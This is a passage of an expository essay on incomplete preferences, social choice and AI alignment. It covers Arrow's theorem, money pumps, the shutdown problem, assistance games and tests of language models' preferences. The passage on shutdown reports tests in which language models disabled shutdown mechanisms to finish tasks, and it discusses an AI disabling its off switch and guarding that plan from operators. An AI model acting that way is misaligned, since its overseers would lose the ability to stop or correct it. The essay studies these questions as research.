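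These results depend on people forming their rankings independently and with a good deal of randomness. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the people who label training data usually rank only a few responses. In a Nobel lecture, Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, argues that the frequency of cycles depends on the subject. Voters may be quite consistent when a government's failure to prevent a famine outrages them all, but majority rule is thoroughly inconsistent when everyone wants a larger share of a cake. For example, here are three ways to divide six slices:

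| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two people gain from a move from X to Y, two from Y to Z, and two from Z back to X.

There is less evidence about how often cycles occur in practice. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had groups of five professional designers rank pictures from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour. No individual designer's rankings contained a cycle. On every criterion, the groups' majority judgements formed cycles no more often than the 21.1 per cent expected from random rankings. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. It found that a majority preferred GPT-4 to each of the other models in the sample, although the votes did not put all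 the models in one consistent order.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output, rather than people, as voters on which language model was best. It found at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a widely used knowledge test, though it tried every set of three measures and so had many chances to find one.

Even when there is a cycle, we may still be able to rank some responses above others. If we put responses that belong to a common cycle on the same level, every response beats all those on lower levels, as Liu and colleagues prove for cases without ties. In the three-person example, responses A, B and C share the top level and E is below them.

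People who disagree about which option is best may still agree about which options are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each, and for 79.4 per cent of the prompts, at least two of the three annotators accepted more than one response. Ranking responses by how many people accept them can't produce a cycle, because every response gets a number. But if everyone accepts A, B and C, the count doesn't distinguish between them, and the result also depends on how strict each person is.

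### What rankings leave out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble with majority voting is more general. Arrow considered rules that turn people's orderings into one complete and transitive ordering. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out four conditions on such a rule:

- It works for every possible set of individual orderings.
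- If everyone prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

With at least three outcomes and a finite number of people, no rule meets all four conditions. Unanimity avoids the problem only because it can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. A general rule for ranking those pairs as well must therefore either let other outcomes affect how it ranks a pair or make one person a dictator.

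Liu and colleagues give an example in which including a third response changes which of the other two wins. Two people rank three responses in the order x, y, z, and three people rank them z, x, y. If each person gives 2 points to their favourite and 1 to the next, x gets 7 points, z gets 6 and y gets 2. But three of the five people prefer z to x, so z would win if y were not on the list. A standard reward model also gives x the highest score, so a language model fully optimised for that score would always produce x.

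The usual way around Arrow's theorem is to keep only the ordering that everyone shares and choose among its undominated options. Rodemann and colleagues object that this wastes information if people's rankings reflect underlying scores. Suppose one person slightly prefers A to B, while a million people strongly prefer B to A. Both options are undominated, and the shared ordering doesn't show how many people prefer each option or how strongly.

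Rodemann and colleagues would rather base alignment on principles that people accept than on how people behave. Many people whose choices violate transitivity still endorse it, for example. Rodemann and colleagues recommend using transitivity to infer everything that follows from a person's answers, then asking only about the remaining pairs. This guarantees a consistent ordering, but it can hide a conflict. Someone who used the method to ask about neighbouring outcomes in Nebel's series of pains would infer that a year of agony is better than 34 million years of mild discomfort, without ever asking whether the person agreed.

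Rodemann and colleagues also suggest recording signs of how strongly people hold their preferences as they answer. This would recover some of the lost information, but Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds when we know the strength of each person's preferences on that person's own scale. Roberts explains that we can measure how much someone prefers x to y only by comparing that difference with another one, which involves a third outcome, and Arrow's conditions don't let a third outcome affect how we rank x and y. To make progress, we have to compare one person's gains with another's losses.

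### Rough comparisons between people

Economists had long disagreed about whether such comparisons are possible. Utilitarians added up everyone's utility, which assumes that a unit means the same for each person. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others objected that these comparisons have no scientific basis, because nobody can see into another person's mind. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, developed a range of positions between these extremes.

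Sen's later lecture illustrates the idea with the burning of Rome. If we require unanimity, we can't call the fire a change for the worse if the emperor Nero enjoyed it. But we hardly need an exact scale to judge that Nero gained less than all the other Romans together lost. If Nero gained 100 units and a million others lost one each, the fire would be an improvement only if a unit for Nero counted more than 10,000 times as much as a unit for anyone else.

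We can apply this by giving people weights, limiting the weights to a range, and ranking x above y only if x has the higher weighted total throughout the range. Suppose a unit of Leo's utility counts for at least half as much as a unit of Maya's and at most twice as much. They have four options, with utilities measured as changes from today:

| Option | Maya | Leo | Total if Leo's weight is ½ | Total if Leo's weight is 2 |
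|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | +10 | −3 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Plan Y | +3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan Z | +1 | −4 | −1 | −7 |

The totals change linearly with Leo's weight, so we need to check only the two ends of its range. Plan X is best and plan Z is worst at both ends. Plan Y is better than no change if Leo's weight is below 1.5 and worse if it is above 1.5, so those two options remain unranked.

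This method ranks five of the six pairs. Unanimity ranks only two, since Maya and Leo agree only that X and Y are both better than Z. Unanimity therefore leaves three undominated options (X, Y and no change), while the weighted totals leave only X. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes Sen's ordering as more complete than unanimity but less complete than utilitarianism. Using a single weight would rank every pair, and allowing every positive weight would give the same ordering as unanimity.

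The weighted totals work like the sets of utility functions that represent an incomplete ordering. An AI could use any one of these totals as a compatible utility function, but it would then have to rank plan Y against no change.

Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. People also seem able to make such comparisons. For example, someone deciding whether to have psychotherapy compares their present self with a future self who may have a very different personality.

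Weighted totals are seriously limited because they ignore how gains and losses are distributed. If 95 people each gain 1 and five people each lose 10, the gains outweigh the losses unless the losses count for at least 1.9 times as much as the gains. Sen notes that other rules can take inequality into account if we can also compare how well off people are, not just how much they gain or lose.

Sen writes about people's welfare, but the same calculation could combine their moral judgements. If half of humanity greatly preferred F, flourishing with much freedom, and the other half only slightly preferred C, flourishing with much cohesion, every reasonable weighting might rank F higher. Someone would still have to decide which weightings are reasonable, and whether a fanatic's stronger convictions should count for more. The method also requires numbers for each person's judgements, and nobody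 can supply one for N, the strange world.

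## Should an AI leave incomparable outcomes unranked?

An AI can make decisions without ranking every pair of outcomes. It can keep a partial ordering, rule out any option that is worse than another, and then pick from the rest or ask people to pick. The best-known objection is that a series of swaps could leave such an AI with something worse than it started with, but the AI can prevent this by taking account of options it has already turned down. A harder problem is what it should do when its ordering doesn't rank the remaining options. If it picks arbitrarily, people are hardly safer than with an AI that ranks every pair. If it asks people to choose, it first has to notice that the options are incomparable, and language models have done badly at this in tests.

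### Two rules for choosing

Suppose an AI stores a partial ordering as a set of utility functions, as in a multi-utility representation. There are two common rules for choosing:

- Maximality: choose any undominated option.
- E-admissibility: choose any option that is best on at least one utility function in the set.

The two functions that represent the six-world ordering give these values to F (flourishing with much freedom), C (flourishing with much cohesion) and N (the strange world):

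| Utility function | F | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| u₂ | 3 | 4 | −1 |

None of these worlds beats another on both functions, so maximality allows all three. N is best on u₁ and C is best on u₂, so E-admissibility allows N and C but rules out F. This is odd, because the person's ordering doesn't rank C above F.

Suppose we add a third function that gives F 4, C 3 and N −1, and agrees with the other two about the remaining worlds. The ordering doesn't change, but E-admissibility now allows F. E-admissibility, unlike maximality, depends on which functions we use to represent the ordering. The two rules agree when outcomes are certain and the set of functions contains every compatible one, because every undominated option is then best on some function in the set.

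In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) define both rules and point out that they satisfy a minimal test of rationality. If we narrow down one batch of options, then add the rest and narrow down again, we get the same selection as if we had considered everything at once. But either rule may leave several options, and the AI still has to do something.

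### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone worse off even though each trade fits their preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory. The simplest pump exploits a cycle of preferences, like the one in the mere addition paradox.

The argument against incomplete preferences needs only three options, such as the school and the two hospices, which differ by one bed. Suppose an AI can't compare the school with either hospice and plans to build the larger hospice.

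1. Someone offers the school in exchange for the larger hospice. Neither is better, so the AI may accept.
2. Someone offers the smaller hospice in exchange for the school. Again neither is better, so the AI may accept.

The AI has lost one bed and gained nothing. In the six-world example, the same kind of pump leads from F through N to extinction.

An AI that maximises a single compatible utility function can't make both trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* adds that agents who follow expected utility theory and use foresight avoid exploitation even when the series of offers is infinite.

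The two pumps differ in that someone with cyclical preferences wants to make every trade, while the AI's preferences merely permit its trades, and it could refuse either one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley used this difference in *There are no coherence theorems* to attack a common argument that advanced AIs will maximise expected utility. The argument is that anything that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a course of action that is worse than another available one, and that advanced AIs will avoid such mistakes. Thornley denies the first premise, because an AI with incomplete preferences can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it previously turned down. In the hospice example, the AI could still accept the school, but it would then refuse the smaller hospice because it had given up a larger one.

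Adam Bales, another philosopher, also argued in 2023 that the need to avoid exploitation doesn't show that advanced AIs will maximise expected utility.

Thornley's policy makes an AI's choices depend on which options it has already turned down. Two AIs could face the same choice between the school and the smaller hospice, and one might have to refuse the hospice while the other is free to take it. This seems harmless, but the AI has to remember those earlier options.

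Memory alone also doesn't stop the AI from missing gains. Suppose the AI starts with the smaller hospice and could swap it for the school, and then the school for the larger hospice. If it accepts only strict improvements, it refuses the school and never gets the extra bed. To avoid this, it has to consider the second swap when deciding on the first.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that combines memory with planning. The AI compares whole plans instead of single trades, and picks any acceptable plan that was not worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an AI following this rule never ends up with a plan that is worse than another available one. The result holds whether the AI replans at every step or reasons backwards from its final choices. It extends to decisions that involve chance, but for an AI that replans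 at every step, the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the AI plans to do afterwards.

So the hospice example shows that an AI with incomplete preferences needs a better rule than judging each trade in isolation, but it doesn't show that an AI's preferences must be complete.

### Would the AI complete its preferences anyway?

John Wentworth and David Lorell accept that an AI can have incomplete preferences, but argue that it will have a reason to get rid of them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they imagine that they have to share a pizza and that each can veto any change of topping. These are some of their utilities:

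| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. As a pair, they therefore have incomplete preferences.

Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David's average utility rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

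The deal may need adjusting. If they get the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni three times as often as mushroom for anchovy, giving up both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. But David could allow the swap from anchovy to pepperoni with a probability of one third. They would then eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both averages would rise by 0.25.

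The deal gives the pair a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same thing can happen inside a single AI whenever it ranks one outcome above another and can't compare a third with either. In the six-world example, the person ranks today's world above lasting subjugation and has no view about N. An AI with this ordering could gain by trading subjugation for N and N for today's world. It would then rank N between the two, although nobody has judged N to be better than subjugation.

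Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. The argument assumes that the AI plans ahead when it makes the deal but not when it trades. An AI that also planned ahead when trading might accept a worse pizza to exchange it for a better one later. The value of each topping would then depend on which offers the AI expected, and would change as it learned more.

In a related reply, Thornley argued that an AI that looks ahead doesn't need the deal. If it can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, it can accept the anchovy without ranking it above mushroom. An AI that can't look ahead never finds out that it missed the pepperoni, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Someone with more foresight, such as the AI's designer, might want to complete its preferences, and Thornley allows that training might also complete them.

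Even a designer doesn't always gain by making an AI rank incomparable outcomes. Suppose an AI can't compare A and B. In half of all cases, picking A loses the chance of a better A, and in the other half, picking B loses the chance of a better B. The AI misses an improvement half the time, whether it always picks A, always picks B or tosses a coin.

Petersen's own rule may also gradually complete the AI's preferences, since each choice can limit later ones. Suppose an AI turns down F for N and then unexpectedly can swap N for today's world. It must refuse, because today's world is worse than F, which it has already turned down. From then on it acts as if N were better than today's world.

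Petersen proves that if the available outcomes are incomparable with each other, and none is worse than anything the AI has seen, the AI may still pick any of them, however many choices it has made. F, C and N meet these conditions in the six-world example, so the rule never forces the AI to rank them. A further result guarantees at least one permanently open option for each group of comparable outcomes, but it requires comparability to be transitive. It doesn't apply to the six worlds, because F and C are both comparable with today's world but not with each other.

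In the comments, Wentworth objected that these results concern what the AI is permitted to do, not what it does, and that once it has settled on a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't decide between hay and water and sets off at random towards one of them. Once we see its direction, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred one to the other.

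The disagreement matters because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful AI that neither resists nor seeks being switched off. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley's theorem about why this is difficult assumes, among other things, that the AI's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which options are available, and that the AI doesn't care whether it has tampered with its off switch if the results are the same. Under these assumptions, an AI acts on whichever results it prefers, and many AIs would expect to achieve more by staying on. Thornley proposes that an AI should have no preference between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times, so that it has no reason to give up anything to change the time.

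Wentworth doubts that permitting an AI to leave the switch alone is enough to prevent tampering. An AI that may either leave the switch alone or disable it could choose to disable it and then protect that plan from its operators. Petersen replied that gaps in the AI's preferences are only one part of Thornley's proposal, and that other conditions are supposed to rule out tampering.

The same doubt applies to human values. An AI that can't compare F with C could pick C at random and make it permanent. People would then get the same result as from an AI that ranked C above F from the beginning. To protect people, the AI needs a rule for what to do when it can't compare two outcomes, such as waiting or asking.

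### When should a robot ask?

Benavoli and colleagues study this question with a model called the assistance game, based on earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot tries to maximise a person's utility, which only the person knows. The person first sends the robot some examples of their preferences. The robot then has a plan and three possible actions:

- carry out the plan at once
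- do nothing
- defer to the person, who can either let the plan go ahead or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10, while doing nothing is worth 0:

| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never makes mistakes | 6 |
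| Defer to a person who is wrong one time in ten | 5 |
| Defer to a person who is wrong half the time | 1 |

Deferring to a person is valuable because the person can stop a bad plan, but it becomes less valuable as the person makes more mistakes. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth 10, acting at once would give 10, while deferring to someone who is wrong one time in ten would give 9 on average.

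Benavoli and colleagues prove these relationships in general. If the person makes no mistakes, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives. If the person makes mistakes, a robot that is certain of the person's utility function never does best by deferring, but an uncertain robot may. If asking has any downside for the person, a robot that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

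In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a person's utility from 30 noisy comparisons. It never deferred when it used only its best estimate of that utility, but it sometimes did when it also tracked its uncertainty. Three methods of approximating that uncertainty led to similar decisions.

### How forced choices make people look unreliable

Developers often ask people which of two responses is better without letting them answer that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues then consider a person with two utility functions that sometimes conflict. They suppose that this person, when forced to choose, takes a weighted average of the two functions, and that the weights vary a little each time.

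For example, suppose one world is 3 units better than another for freedom but 2 units worse for cohesion. If w is the weight on freedom, the difference in weighted utility is

3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2.

The person therefore chooses the freer world whenever w is above 0.4. If w averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, they choose it about 84 per cent of the time and the other world about 16 per cent of the time. If the first world were better for both freedom and cohesion, they would choose it every time.

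A robot that assumes the person has one utility function would treat these reversals as mistakes. If it also ignores its own uncertainty, the earlier result implies that deferring is never its best option, even though the person is consistent about everything they can compare. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of collecting preferences for AI alignment is flawed from the start. This slightly overstates the problem, because their own results allow an uncertain robot to defer to someone who seems to make mistakes. But forced choices do hide whether a person was careless or conflicted, and a robot should respond differently in each case.

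Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't compare two options. The robot then learns several utility functions and compares its actions on all of them. The researchers prove that if the person makes no mistakes, no other action dominates deferring to them.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single utility function. Suppose the robot's plan would lead to C, doing nothing would lead to F, and the person can't compare the two. In the model, the person sticks with the status quo unless the plan is better, so deferring leads to F. Carrying out the plan at once leads to C, which is also undominated, so under maximality the robot may impose C. Benavoli and colleagues write that an undecided robot takes no action, but this is an extra rule that doesn't follow from incomplete preferences.

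They also acknowledge that the guarantees can fail when the robot and the person have different beliefs about the world. Two agents may want the same things and still disagree about which plan would achieve them.

### Giving shutdown absolute priority

In tests that Benavoli and colleagues cite, language models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

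Benavoli and colleagues extend the assistance game to this problem. The robot must never block a shutdown the person has ordered or cause one the person hasn't ordered. Preferences about tasks and preferences about shutdown must also be independent of each other. They prove that, under these conditions, the robot's utility is the value of its tasks plus a value for being on or off, and that the second value must change with the person's latest instruction. A robot that learned from examples without those instructions would learn whichever setting people chose more often, and would then either resist shutdown or seek it.

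The simplest solution is to give the robot a bonus for obeying, but enough tasks can outweigh any finite bonus. If each task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 25 outweighs any two tasks, but three could outweigh it. An infinite bonus wouldn't work either, because every obedient option would have the same infinite value, whether the task was useful or useless.

The researchers therefore use a lexicographic ordering, which ranks outcomes first by obedience and then by the value of the robot's tasks. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, so some differences are too large for any number of smaller ones to outweigh.

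Absolute priorities cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else and so refuses to drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a death. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot is switched off.

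That helps with interpreting the command, but it doesn't remove uncertainty. A robot could nearly always make itself slightly less likely to miss a shutdown command, such as by checking its receiver again. If that came before everything else, it might never start its task. An absolute priority for human survival has the same flaw. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to build such a system to future work.

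### Returning hard choices to people

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options can be "on a par", and she wants AI systems to hand such choices to people. She objects that most AI systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project that Chang leads with the robotics researcher Nick Hawes. The project uses simplified models to develop systems that can also recognise when options are on a par.

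One application is a recruitment system that compares candidates according to an employer's criteria. When two candidates are good in different ways and neither is better overall, the system alerts the hiring committee instead of picking one. The committee decides what matters most in this case, and its answer affects both the appointment and the system's later decisions. The team is also working on an app to help people with difficult personal choices.

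Chang has another reason for leaving these choices to people. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang thinks people can make an option better by committing to it. Someone might be unable to rank Tom, Dick and Harry as partners, but committing to Harry makes him the best person to spend their life with. If they instead drift into a relationship with Harry, he remains on a par with the others. Chang believes machines can never make such commitments. In a later interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang still says parity corrects a basic mistake in ethics, law and economics, and connects it to AI alignment.

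Dearnaley's proposal leaves unranked pairs to engineers. Under Chang's approach, the ordering also becomes more complete over time, but people make each addition when they face a real choice. The system still has to work out which other choices each answer applies to. A committee that prefers an imaginative candidate to a careful one for a design job may not want the same preference applied when hiring an accountant.

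In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that current AI agents can't carry out such a plan because they are fundamentally designed to optimise. One common design gives an agent several objectives and looks for undominated options, but Wang argues that this can't identify incomparable options. For example, a policy that saves a hundred lives doesn't dominate one that saves nobody and costs a dollar less, but hardly anyone would find the choice difficult. An agent that asked for help whenever neither option dominated the other would constantly interrupt people, and one that asked less often would need some other way to recognise a hard choice. Wang calls this the identification problem, and also describes a resolution problem, which is how an agent could settle a hard choice once it has found one.

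Even an AI that recognised hard choices perfectly could interrupt people very often. In the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, people who had the option of tossing a coin did so in 30 per cent of cases. A hospital might accept that many referrals, but a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour could not refer that share to people. It also isn't clear whom an AI should ask about a choice between F and C, because the choice affects everyone, and one operator's commitment to cohesion doesn't make cohesion best for people who would rather be free.

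### Is expected utility the right standard?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop treating expected utility as the standard for either people or AIs. They accept the arguments by Thornley, Bales and Petersen that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility. They add that maximising it isn't enough for good reasoning, because the theory requires preferences to be consistent with each other but sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable, so even a paperclip maximiser can satisfy every axiom.

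They also question whether AI systems need preferences about everything. A tool can have consistent preferences within its task without ranking whole worlds. A translation program, for example, has to compare translations of a sentence but doesn't need to compare F with C. On this view, many gaps in an AI's ordering are deliberate design choices.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a deeper objection to using preferences as a target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often in response to a particular situation, and that these preferences change with the situation. Even a perfect record of someone's preferences would therefore omit the reasons behind them. The researchers would rather align each AI with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects agree on those standards.

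Their approach would avoid many of the comparisons that cause trouble for a single utility function. It works best for AIs with narrow jobs. A general assistant that helps a government plan for the next century would still affect the balance between freedom and cohesion. The norms of its role might conflict or might not cover the case. People would then need to decide what the assistant should do, as Chang also wants.

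### Do language models have complete preferences?

Training may settle whether an AI's preferences are complete without anyone deciding, although the debate so far assumes that designers can choose. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether a utility function could explain how language models chose between pairs of outcomes. The fit improved as the models became more capable. The paper concludes that large models develop value systems of their own, and that researchers should study and control these directly because correcting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough.

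As *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains, the method uses a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

An AI's answers can closely fit a utility function that ranks every option even if the AI can't compare some of them. Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce the answers of someone who reliably prefers the larger hospice to the smaller one but can't compare either with the school. A Thurstonian model can, if it gives the school's utility a very large standard deviation. With average utilities of 1 for the larger hospice, 0 for the smaller one and 0.5 for the school, and standard deviations of 0.43 for each hospice and 10 for the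 school, the model predicts that the larger hospice will be chosen over the smaller one 95 per cent of the time. It predicts that the larger hospice will be chosen over the school 52 per cent of the time, and the school over the smaller hospice equally often.

Newer models also give answers that fit a utility function well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven language models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, then used them to predict other choices by the same models. The predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 per cent of the time for every model and subject. If all the errors came from questions that the models answered at random, only about 11 per cent of the answers would have been random, because about half of random answers would be predicted correctly by chance.

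However, a model can answer a question consistently without a real basis for the comparison. The same paper used these rankings in behavioural experiments and found a gap between the models' apparent utilities and their behaviour. A stated preference may not motivate a model when it performs a task.

The way researchers ask the questions can also make preferences seem complete. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models had to name their choice with a single token, the smallest unit of text that they produce. Before choosing, a model gives every possible token a score, and the paper treats the scores of the permitted answers as utilities. Any two scores can be ranked or are equal, so this method can't detect options that a model treats as incomparable. The models' investment choices were economically coherent, but they also changed with features that should have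 made no economic difference.

Asking for amounts of money is a stricter test than asking for choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items, as some AI agents now do when they act for a user. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, exchanging the $20 item for the $30 one should be worth $10 to them. The models' answers often didn't add up in this way, and the researchers conclude that no single utility function can represent them faithfully. A model can therefore rank options consistently but still give contradictory estimates of how much better one is than another.

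Some of a model's choices may be inconsistent because it contains several orderings. Chawla and colleagues explain models' choices as mixtures of orderings. They found that models with different overall rankings in the runaway-car dilemmas can share some of the underlying orderings. They warn that a single utility function may average over coherent views that different users would accept.

Unlike these studies, *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models identify comparisons that have no answer. It gave models a partial ordering of someone else's preferences and asked them to compare bundles of items that the ordering left unranked, so the right answer was "can't decide". In a follow-up, two models almost never gave this answer, although they were always right when the ordering did settle the question. Describing the preferences in ordinary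 language instead of symbols made no difference. The models tended to add an assumption, often a lexicographic one, and then give a definite answer. An assistant built on such a model would rarely leave a hard choice to its user, because it would not detect that the user's preferences did not settle it.
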